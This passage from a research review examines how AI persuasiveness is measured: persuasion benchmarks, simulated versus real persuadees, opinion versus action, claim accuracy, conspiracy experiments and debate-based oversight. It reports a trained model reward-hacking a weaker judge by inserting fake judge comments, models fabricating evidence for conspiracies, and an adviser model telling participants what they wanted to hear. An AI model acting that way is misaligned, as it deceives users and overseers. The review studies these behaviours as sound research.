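| False Claim | Convince someone of a factual falsehood | Manipulative | −0.57 |

The five tests of rational persuasion correlated moderately with one another (mean 0.56), while the three manipulation tests had almost no correlation with each other (0.03) or with the rational tests (0.06). This pattern is suggestive at best, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping only eight tests, and no grouping was distinguishable from chance after they corrected for that. Benign Request also may not belong with the rational tests, because its instructions offer the model fifteen manipulative strategies.

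General capability explains some of the agreement. The model ranking on Subjective Opinion was closer to the capability ranking than to the ranking on any other persuasion test. When the researchers controlled for capability, the mean correlation between tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15, and the correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01. Those two tests apparently agreed only because more capable models did better on both.

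The figure for False Claim is negative for a different reason. The test's task is to write short paragraphs of misleading evidence for a false answer, and the more capable models often didn't do this. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the falsehood instead of supporting it. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs that were refusals or corrections ranged from 12% to 84%, and the models with the highest shares generally scored lowest.

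A score of this kind therefore combines how often a model tries to persuade with how often it succeeds when it tries. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%. It may have argued mainly for the falsehoods that were easiest to defend, which would have raised its success rate. If declined paragraphs never convinced anyone, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that declined 12% of the time and succeeded at the median rate would score 55%, despite being less persuasive when it tried. Counting only the supporting paragraphs also raised the test's mean correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

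Outright refusals had a smaller effect. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and it and GPT-OSS-120B both refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. A refusal scored zero in the main results because it persuades nobody. Excluding refusals and empty replies raised the mean correlation over the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.34. Readers can rarely make this adjustment to published scores, because five of the seven academic studies behind the tests don't mention refusals.

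Someone worried about misuse needs to know a model's ability and willingness separately, because a model that won't manipulate today might if someone got around its safeguards. Kowal and colleagues' test of attempts, described earlier, measures only willingness. For advice, a model that corrects a falsehood when told to defend it is probably preferable to one that complies, so a low score on False Claim could be a good sign. A low score on Subjective Opinion more likely means the model is weak. The two scores could therefore correlate with advice quality in opposite directions, although nobody has tested either relationship.

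The comparison has other limits. The researchers ran only adapted versions of the tests. Every test used the same persuadee and the same judge, both made by OpenAI, which also made two of the fifteen models. Sharing them should have made the tests agree more, so the published versions may agree even less. But a persuadee that is easy to convince can hide real differences between strong persuaders. The researchers measured indirect refusals only for False Claim, so the other tests' scores may also include some.

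In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) found even less agreement among tests of manipulation. They put six models in five situations: bargaining, selling a product, debating a factual claim, sharing a common resource, and serving on a committee that assesses candidates. When the prompt explicitly allowed manipulation, the average correlation between the models' rankings in any two situations was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative as a seller.

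With only six models, a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so the individual figures mean little. The scores also measure different things. The debate score depends on whether anyone changed their mind, while the others count what the model did, such as how many of a buyer's five questions it answered misleadingly, and are closer to measures of willingness. In the selling task, which most resembles advice, product quality affected the models' honesty more than three times as strongly as the prompt's permission to manipulate did. A buyer who learned to trust a model while shopping for good products might therefore be misled about a defective one.

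### Simulated and real persuadees

None of these tests tried to persuade a real person. Simulated persuadees are a reasonable substitute if they respond like people, or at least if the models that persuade them best also persuade people best. The small check by Han and colleagues, described earlier, gave only modest support for the first condition and couldn't test the second.

In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) ran the same experiment on about 1,200 American adults, 1,200 simulated versions of those adults, and 1,200 invented people. Each participant either read a statement about climate change and plastic or had a short chat with a model that used one of four strategies, such as asking people to picture their future selves.

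The simulated participants changed much more than the real ones. On a measure of sustainable consumption, rescaled from 0 to 1, real people's scores rose by about 0.02, compared with 0.14 for their simulated versions and 0.25 for the invented people. The questionnaire also asked how much single-use plastic participants used, which a single chat could hardly have changed. Real people gave almost the same answers before and after the chat, but the simulated ones changed theirs, possibly because the models produced the answers that would look best. Doudkin and colleagues call the overall pattern a "synthetic persuasion paradox".

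Inflated scores could still rank persuaders correctly if the inflation were similar for all of them. Doudkin and colleagues correlated the effects of the four strategies on invented people with their effects on real people, and some of the correlations were strongly negative (one was −0.97). But the study can't settle whether the rankings match, because each correlation rests on only four points and the strategies differed very little in their effects on real people.

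The simulation used to choose those strategies didn't pick out ones that worked on people. The researchers first tried seven strategies in 15,000 conversations with simulated people and kept four of the most successful, but real people barely responded to those four. One of the strategies they dropped was scientific information. In the petition experiments described below, giving people information was among the best ways to change their opinions, though on different topics. Nobody knows whether it would have worked better here.

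More detailed personas are one possible remedy. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) presents 1,000 simulated people whose views come from particular experiences. In one example, two people both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend, but one remembers a leaking tent and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first person but wouldn't help the second. Older benchmarks often give the person being persuaded a belief and a desire but no such history, so an argument can succeed without addressing the person's actual reasons.

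Zhuang and colleagues compared their benchmark with three older ones, using DeepSeek as the persuader throughout. They tried three persuasion methods and had three different models play and judge the persuadee:

| Model playing and judging the persuadee | Success on the older benchmarks | Success on *A Thousand Faces* |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 78–100% | 20–37% |
| GPT-5 nano | 65–89% | 25–49% |
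| Qwen3.6-35B | 72–93% | 5–10% |

Some of the fall may come from stricter scoring. Each benchmark kept its own rules, and *A Thousand Faces* counts a success only if the persuadee explicitly accepts the position without outstanding conditions. Results also depend heavily on which model plays and judges the persuadee. Using the simplest persuasion method, DeepSeek succeeded 25% of the time with GPT-5 nano in that role and 5% with Qwen. Neither figure is an estimate of how often DeepSeek would persuade a person.

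The lower scores aren't necessarily more realistic, because no real people took part as persuadees. Three graduate students who read the conversations without knowing which benchmark they came from found the new characters' personal reasons easier to identify than those in one older benchmark (6.6 against 5.9 out of 7). This shows that the characters are more believable to readers, but not that real people would yield to the same arguments. The three persuasion methods ranked in the same order whichever model played the persuadee. But DeepSeek was the persuader for all three, so this doesn't show that different persuader models would keep their order too.

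The persuader in this benchmark always argues for a factual judgement that the researchers checked against published sources. Success therefore moves the persuadee toward the evidence, as good advice should. But a model that could argue just as well for a falsehood would get the same score.

### Opinions and actions

Persuasion tests that use real people can still disagree with one another. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled twelve comparisons between models and human persuaders. On average the two were equally persuasive, but chance explained only about a quarter of the variation between results. The model, the form of conversation and the subject together seemed to account for much of the rest, though twelve results are too few to separate their effects. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3 to Claude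 3.7. Only one comparison measured what people did, which was to choose an answer in a quiz. The others measured people's stated opinions and intentions, or how persuasive they found a message.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured opinions and actions in the same experiments, recruiting 14,779 UK adults across two studies. Most participants chatted with a model about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, and the rest chatted about something neutral. The researchers told the persuading models to get people to sign without revealing that aim. Participants counted as having signed only if they submitted their name and email address on the petition's own form.

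Persuasive conversations raised the petition's signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition, by about 8 pence per person in the first study. The models could therefore influence actions, at least small ones, among people who were paid to take part.

However, conversations that changed opinions more didn't reliably produce more signatures. Across the first study's fifteen persuasive conditions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), the effects on support for the petition and on signing it correlated at 0.05. In the second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

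The two studies have only fifteen and eight data points, too few to show that there is no relationship. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. If both studies estimate the same underlying correlation, combining them gives about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. A moderate relationship is therefore still possible, but one strong enough to justify measuring opinion change instead of action looks unlikely. Measurement noise has little effect on this conclusion. In the second study, sampling error accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in signing between strategies, and correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.18 to about 0.22.

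The points in the first study's correlation mix models with prompts, and those in the second study's are strategies, each averaged over four models. The experiments therefore also don't directly show whether a leaderboard of models based on opinions would match one based on signatures.

The results for information are stronger evidence that effects on opinion and action differ. In the first study, prompts that told the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but the two kinds of prompt had almost the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points). In the second study, the same strategy was again among the best at changing opinions but came last of the eight for signing. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the model combine all the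 others. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the fact in the first study, but preregistered the analysis for the second.

In both studies, the conditions in which participants reported learning more also changed their opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

A likely explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. In another exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. The supporters didn't need many more facts, but a prompt could still get them to act. Similarly, people who seek advice often already believe they should do something, such as save more or see a doctor, and may benefit most from help with doing it. A test that measures only changes of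 opinion would miss that benefit. Counting actions would capture it, but would also include actions that did the person no good.

The effect on action also varies with the subject. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. The comparison group read cards that argued for one side. Chatting with the model changed more beliefs than the cards did on policy and investments, with mixed results on health. Its effects on behaviour were less consistent:

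| Subject | Willingness to take a further step | Willingness to give up or risk money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people willing to sign a petition | No detectable difference in donations |
| Investments | No detectable difference in requests to see an adviser | More people staked a bonus on their chosen investments |
| Health supplements | No detectable difference in requests to see an adviser | No detectable difference in paying for a trial |

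The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know this when they made their choices. The differences between topics may partly come from the comparison cards. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group and were unusually effective, which left the model less room to do better. The study also tested only one model, so it can't show whether the best persuader on investments would be the best on health. It does show that a model's result on one topic can be a poor predictor of its influence on another.

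Results also differed by country. Participants in India were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their beliefs had strengthened less. This may reflect how readily people in each country commit to things in general, but it is another case in which belief and behaviour didn't match.

In all these studies, the researchers gave the model a position to promote. An ordinary adviser chooses its own recommendation, as the advisers did in the donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants could win £97 in a lottery and had to decide in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The researchers explained the task to both kinds of adviser without telling them to raise or lower the donation.

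Participants rated the model's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations, and rated the model as more trustworthy and more rational. Yet average donations were £25.80 with the model, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Compared with no advice, the interval for the model's effect runs from about £10 less to £1 more. The ratings also measure only how convincing people found the advice, which is a weaker measure of persuasion than an actual change of opinion.

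The chat records may explain why a convincing adviser made so little difference. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also endorsed what the participant was planning to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The model apparently adjusted its recommendation to suit the participant, which a persuasion test can't detect when it assigns the model a position to argue.

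## Whether convincing answers are accurate answers

A model's score on a test that assigns positions might predict how often its own answers are right, even though the test doesn't measure that. If models persuade people by having better evidence, the more persuasive models will tend to be better informed, and choosing a persuasive model would be a reasonable way to get accurate advice. If models persuade people for some other reason, this way of choosing fails and could even lead to worse advice.

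Accuracy can mean that the claims in an answer are true or that the answer itself is right. A model can argue for a wrong answer using only true claims if it leaves out the facts on the other side. It can also defend a right answer with invented claims. In political experiments, researchers mostly check the claims, because few policy questions have an agreed right answer. With quizzes and conspiracy theories, they can check the answers too.

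### Persuasiveness and accuracy in political arguments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, was then the largest study of what makes models persuasive. The researchers had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the score was the difference between their ratings and a control group's. The researchers then used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

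Prompting and post-training (any training after a model's main training on text) raised the score most. Of eight prompts, an instruction to focus on facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than a plain instruction to be persuasive (8.3). Some prompts based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

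Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The method that worked used a reward model, a second model trained on past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry, added less than half a point.

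The models generally persuaded more when they made more factual claims. Across the eight prompts, the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated with the change in opinion at 0.77 on average. This fits the hopeful view that evidence wins people over. But the methods that made models more persuasive mostly made their claims less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
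|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025): other prompts → information prompt | Higher | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment: same change | Higher | 70% → 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment: same change | Higher | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o: August 2024 version → March 2025 version | +3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Open models: adding a reward model | +2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Open models: training on successful past conversations | No detectable change | Up 4.9 points |
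| Average set-up → most persuasive combination | 9.4 → 15.9 points | 84% → 70% |

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is the most relevant to choosing an adviser, because leaderboards also compare released models. The two versions were about the same size and differed mainly in post-training. Someone who chose between them by persuasion score would have picked the one that made more false claims.

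Persuasiveness and accuracy don't always trade off. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same basic conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. General capability seems to raise both, while prompts and training aimed at persuasion can raise persuasiveness at the expense of accuracy. A persuasion leaderboard that ranged from very small models to frontier ones might therefore predict accuracy fairly well overall but still mislead someone choosing among the top few.

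False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but it became no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also had no detectable link with persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims, because a model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation may include some that are less well supported.

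In the most persuasive combination, the models made about 22.5 claims per conversation, roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate. The average set-up had 5.6 claims, about 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate. The most persuasive models therefore gave people about three times as many true claims and seven times as many false ones. Whether that leaves someone better informed depends largely on whether they can tell which claims are true.

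### AI against expert human persuaders

The best evidence on that point comes from a contest between models and people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 6,923 persuadees for four experiments. In the first three, models and human persuaders argued for the same ten policy positions by text, and the models used the information prompt that had worked best in the earlier study. The scores are again shifts on a 100-point scale compared with a control group:

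| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected through a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, they got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. After this coaching, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. No individual human persuader was reliably better than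 the AI.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, its lead was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limits took about 30% off the AI's score without changing the models' knowledge, so much of the score came from how much text the models could deliver.

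The AI was also more persuasive when people made a small real decision. In the fourth experiment, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Claude was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. In the petition experiments described in the previous section, facts about the issue itself were relatively ineffective at getting people to act, so the kind of information probably matters as well as the amount.

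Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. The researchers contacted the persuadees in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

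Some advice only needs a brief effect, because the person makes a single choice soon after the conversation. But advice to exercise or to save every month has to keep influencing what the person does, and a score taken minutes after the chat would greatly overstate how much of that influence lasts. It would therefore also overstate both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

### Counting claims and noticing errors

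Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether people respond more to true claims than to false ones. They counted the checkable claims in conversations from 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and compared each group's average with its effect on opinion. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation without limits on length and speed, and about 12 with them.

The number of claims predicted persuasion with an R-squared of 0.89, where R-squared is the share of the variation between groups that a fitted line accounts for. If listeners had ignored or discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been a better predictor, but its R-squared was only 0.75. Thirteen groups are too few to put much weight on that difference alone, but a more detailed analysis also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion.

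Listeners also barely noticed the errors. After each conversation, they rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Asking users "did you learn something?" would therefore not have identified the less accurate advisers.

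After adjusting for the number of claims, the analysis found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. The previous year, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the researcher Jillian Fisher had called it an open question why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not humans. In the newer data, people who made more claims were also more persuasive, but they couldn't make nearly as many as the AI systems.

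This evidence doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people. The researchers randomly assigned some conversations to the length and speed limits, but those limits affected other things besides the number of claims. A long list of facts may also persuade people by looking like a strong case, even if no single fact convinces them. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, an information prompt made GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the pattern may not hold for every model and topic.

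### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Political studies can show that people fail to notice false claims, but not how often they end up with a wrong answer. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, measured this using ten questions with two options each. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader, quiz takers chose its answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

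The gap between those numbers is weak evidence that people are good at resisting wrong advice, because most of it would exist without any advice. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Without hearing any arguments, they would have agreed with a truthful persuader 70.2% of the time and with a deceptive one 29.8% of the time, a gap of 40 points.

The accuracy formula also depends on how often right advice corrects a wrong answer (p_c) and how often wrong advice makes a right answer wrong (p_w). The accuracy results give rough estimates of both. When Claude argued for right answers, accuracy rose by 12.2 points out of a possible 29.8, so p_c is about 41%. When it argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by 15.1 points out of a possible 70.2, so p_w is about 22%.

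The same calculation works for the human persuaders and for DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested in a follow-up with some different questions. The last column gives the accuracy an adviser would need before its users did better than people working alone:

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | p_c | p_w | Discernment | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70.2% | 26% | 11% | 15 points | 50% |
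| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 41% | 22% | 19 points | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 34% | 23% | 10 points | 68% |

These are net estimates, because quiz takers didn't give a first answer before the chat. They are also uncertain, with standard errors of 7 to 9 points for p_c and about 4 for p_w, so the differences in discernment between persuaders could be due to chance. Quiz takers accepted right advice more readily than wrong advice. But Claude, which was more persuasive than the human persuaders, both corrected more wrong answers and turned more right answers into wrong ones.

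The quiz takers' discernment probably depended on how much they knew. Jones and colleagues used harder questions, and students working alone got only 49% of them right. On the questions that students in the first experiment had felt least sure about, the chat raised average confidence from 21% to 76%, but accuracy didn't improve, going from 51% to 47%.

Liu and colleagues also looked for features of the text that might explain Claude's success. Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of them won more agreement. These words did not explain the AI's success in the data of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, where it used fewer of them than people did and was still more persuasive. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The features that help a model persuade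 therefore seem to differ between tests, and a model can use any of them whether or not its answer is right.

### Conspiracy theories and an instruction to be truthful

Models can also persuade people out of mistaken beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people wrote down why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a model instructed to persuade them otherwise responded to those reasons. Their belief in the theory fell, but this left open whether the model succeeded because it was arguing for something true.

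Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this by having models argue both ways. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers told a model to argue either for it or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100:

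| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the model was on average not detectably more persuasive when it argued for the truth. With the instruction, its ability to mislead people fell by roughly two-thirds, while its ability to correct them hardly changed. This was partly because it stopped cooperating in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, often arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even when it did cooperate, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's.

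Despite this improvement, the truthful version would score lower on a typical persuasion benchmark. If a test assigned the two sides equally often and averaged the results, the standard version would score 12.4 points and the truthful version 7.8. Yet the truthful version is the better adviser on these questions, because it makes fewer false claims and moves people toward the better-supported answer more than twice as far as it moves them away from it.

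The same thing happens when a model has stronger safeguards to begin with. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A benchmark that measured only how well models promoted the theories would rank GPT-5.2 last, for much the same reason that more capable models did badly on the False Claim test described earlier.

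However, telling a model to be accurate doesn't make its conclusions accurate. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard version still raised belief by 11.5 points and the truthful version by 5.1. A model can mislead with accurate claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them, which researchers call paltering. Checking claims one at a time, as the political studies did, would miss most paltering. For someone taking advice, an omission can matter more than any false statement, as it did when the financial adviser passed over a stock's drawbacks.

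These results seem to conflict with the finding that fabrication added nothing to political persuasion, because here discouraging false claims made a model much less persuasive. A possible explanation is that both sides of most political issues have plenty of true facts to use, whereas someone promoting a false theory soon runs short of them. Requiring accuracy would then reduce a model's persuasiveness only a little when its position is sound and much more when it isn't. If so, a persuasion score from a test that enforced accuracy would be a better indicator of the quality of a model's advice than an ordinary score. That idea still needs testing on many models, because the experiment with the instruction used only one.

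User ratings would not have separated good advice from bad in these experiments either. In the first two, participants thought the model that promoted the theory made better arguments than the one that argued against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5 in the first) and gave them more new information. This may be partly because it confirmed a suspicion they already had. The preference may not be general. Across all four experiments, in conversations where the model followed its instructions, participants rated the models that argued against the theories slightly higher.

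### The case for persuasion by evidence

In *Language models are persuasive*, an essay responding to the levers study, Stafford argues that the same findings are good news for human reason because facts and evidence beat psychological tricks. On this view, models have no special power over people. They persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and they have to work with facts that others can check. Stafford compares them to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without gaining the power to make any reader believe any claim.

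In the levers study, 81% of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. In the contest with human experts, some models were more accurate on average than the people, though others were far less accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on what AI persuasion replaces, since much ordinary political advocacy is itself selective or misleading. The same is true of advice. A model that gets a fifth of its facts wrong may be better than a badly informed friend but still a poor substitute for a good doctor.

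The conspiracy experiments also give the optimists some support. The average effects were similar in both directions, but large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points toward the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. When the researchers revealed the deception and a model rebutted the specific false claims, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This was an unusually favourable test of correction, because people who get bad advice from a chatbot seldom get an immediate correction or an admission that the model misled them.

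People were also more cautious about repeating a theory than about believing it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat and said how likely they would be to publish it. After hearing the case against the theory, the percentage who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points. After hearing the case for it from Claude, Grok or Gemini, the percentage rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these rises was clearly more than chance. If people are similarly cautious before acting on advice, changes in stated belief will overstate how much harm a misleading adviser does. But people may be less cautious in private decisions about money or health, which usually don't put their reputation at risk.

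Stafford argues that, in the longer term, people will stop trusting models that sacrifice accuracy, so those models will become less persuasive. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this within a single quiz. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success rate when arguing for right answers showed no clear decline. Quiz takers' rate of agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one.

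Those quiz takers could recognize when Claude was wrong because they already knew many of the answers. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues knew fewer and needed feedback showing the correct answers. With that feedback, they accepted the advice of consistently right models 67% of the time and that of consistently wrong models 21% of the time. Without it, the consistently wrong models persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right ones 38%.

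## Whether the debater who wins is right

In most of the experiments described so far, people heard only one side. A student who hears a model argue for a wrong physics answer may not know enough to find the mistake, but a second model arguing for the right answer might point it out. If opponents usually did this, wrong answers would be harder to defend than right ones, and a good debate record would be some evidence of accuracy. Researchers have tested this by staging debates on questions with known answers and counting how often the winner was right.

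These experiments come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, usually for about three rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. The judge is a person or a weaker model. Researchers compare debate with the single-advocate protocol, in which only one model argues. The judge can usually ask that model questions, and researchers usually assign it the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens the single-advocate protocol to deciding whether to accept one model's answer, although an ordinary adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

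### Debates about unseen stories

The strongest early evidence that persuasive debaters help judges find the right answer comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the 2024 tournament study by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. The judges answered two-option questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. Judges were right this often:

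| Judge | Debate | Single advocate | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

People did better with a lone advocate than with no help, even though the advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time. The verified quotations probably explain much of this, since they gave judges information about a story they couldn't read. LLM judges were less accurate under both protocols when they saw arguments without quotations.

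Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive. In the main method, a model wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. This improves a debater's arguments without giving it more information. They rated 20 debaters in a tournament and had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was right more often when the debaters had higher ratings. Higher-rated debaters argued better for both right and wrong answers, but their advantage was larger when they argued for the right one.

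The same method had the opposite effect with lone advocates. Judges became less accurate as the advocates became more persuasive, because choosing the best draft helped advocates more when they were defending false answers. The researchers suggest that models trained to be honest start out poor at defending false answers, and so have more room to improve at it.

In a smaller test, human judges were also less accurate when the debaters had lower ratings. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though LLM judges had rated those debaters 139 points apart. A debate leaderboard that relies on LLM judges may therefore not rank models by how much they would help people.

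### What an opponent changes

Some of the harm from persuasive lone advocates follows from assigning them the wrong answer half the time. Let r be the share of right answers that the advocate gets the judge to accept, and w the share of wrong ones. Then

advocate's success rate = (r + w) / 2

judge's accuracy = (r + 1 − w) / 2

Adding the two lines gives accuracy = r + 0.5 − success rate. Since r can't be more than 1, if an advocate succeeds 80% of the time, the judge can be right at most 70% of the time. If the advocate always succeeds, the judge is right 50% of the time, the same as chance.

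A debate between two copies of a model has no such limit, because each copy wins half its debates however persuasive it is. Their general skill at persuasion cancels out, leaving only the advantage of having the right answer. Suppose a model's rating is g points higher when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one. By the rating formula given earlier, the judge is then right about 76% of the time if g is 200, and 50% of the time if g is zero. An ordinary debate score averages a model's results over both sides, so two models with the same score can have different values of g.

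An opponent also matters when developers train a model to be convincing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned tricks such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments.

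The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also held up for much longer as training continued, which matters more when there is no answer key to show when to stop.

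This is some evidence that competition favours the truth. But the benefit came from training with a critic, and a user who sees a model's debate score usually doesn't know whether its developers trained it that way.

### Which tasks benefit from debate

The judges in the story experiments lacked information that the debaters had, so an opponent could help them just by quoting a passage that the other side had left out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had found the same benefit with human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a lone advocate. In about half of the mistakes with a lone advocate, the advocate had withheld the evidence the judge needed.

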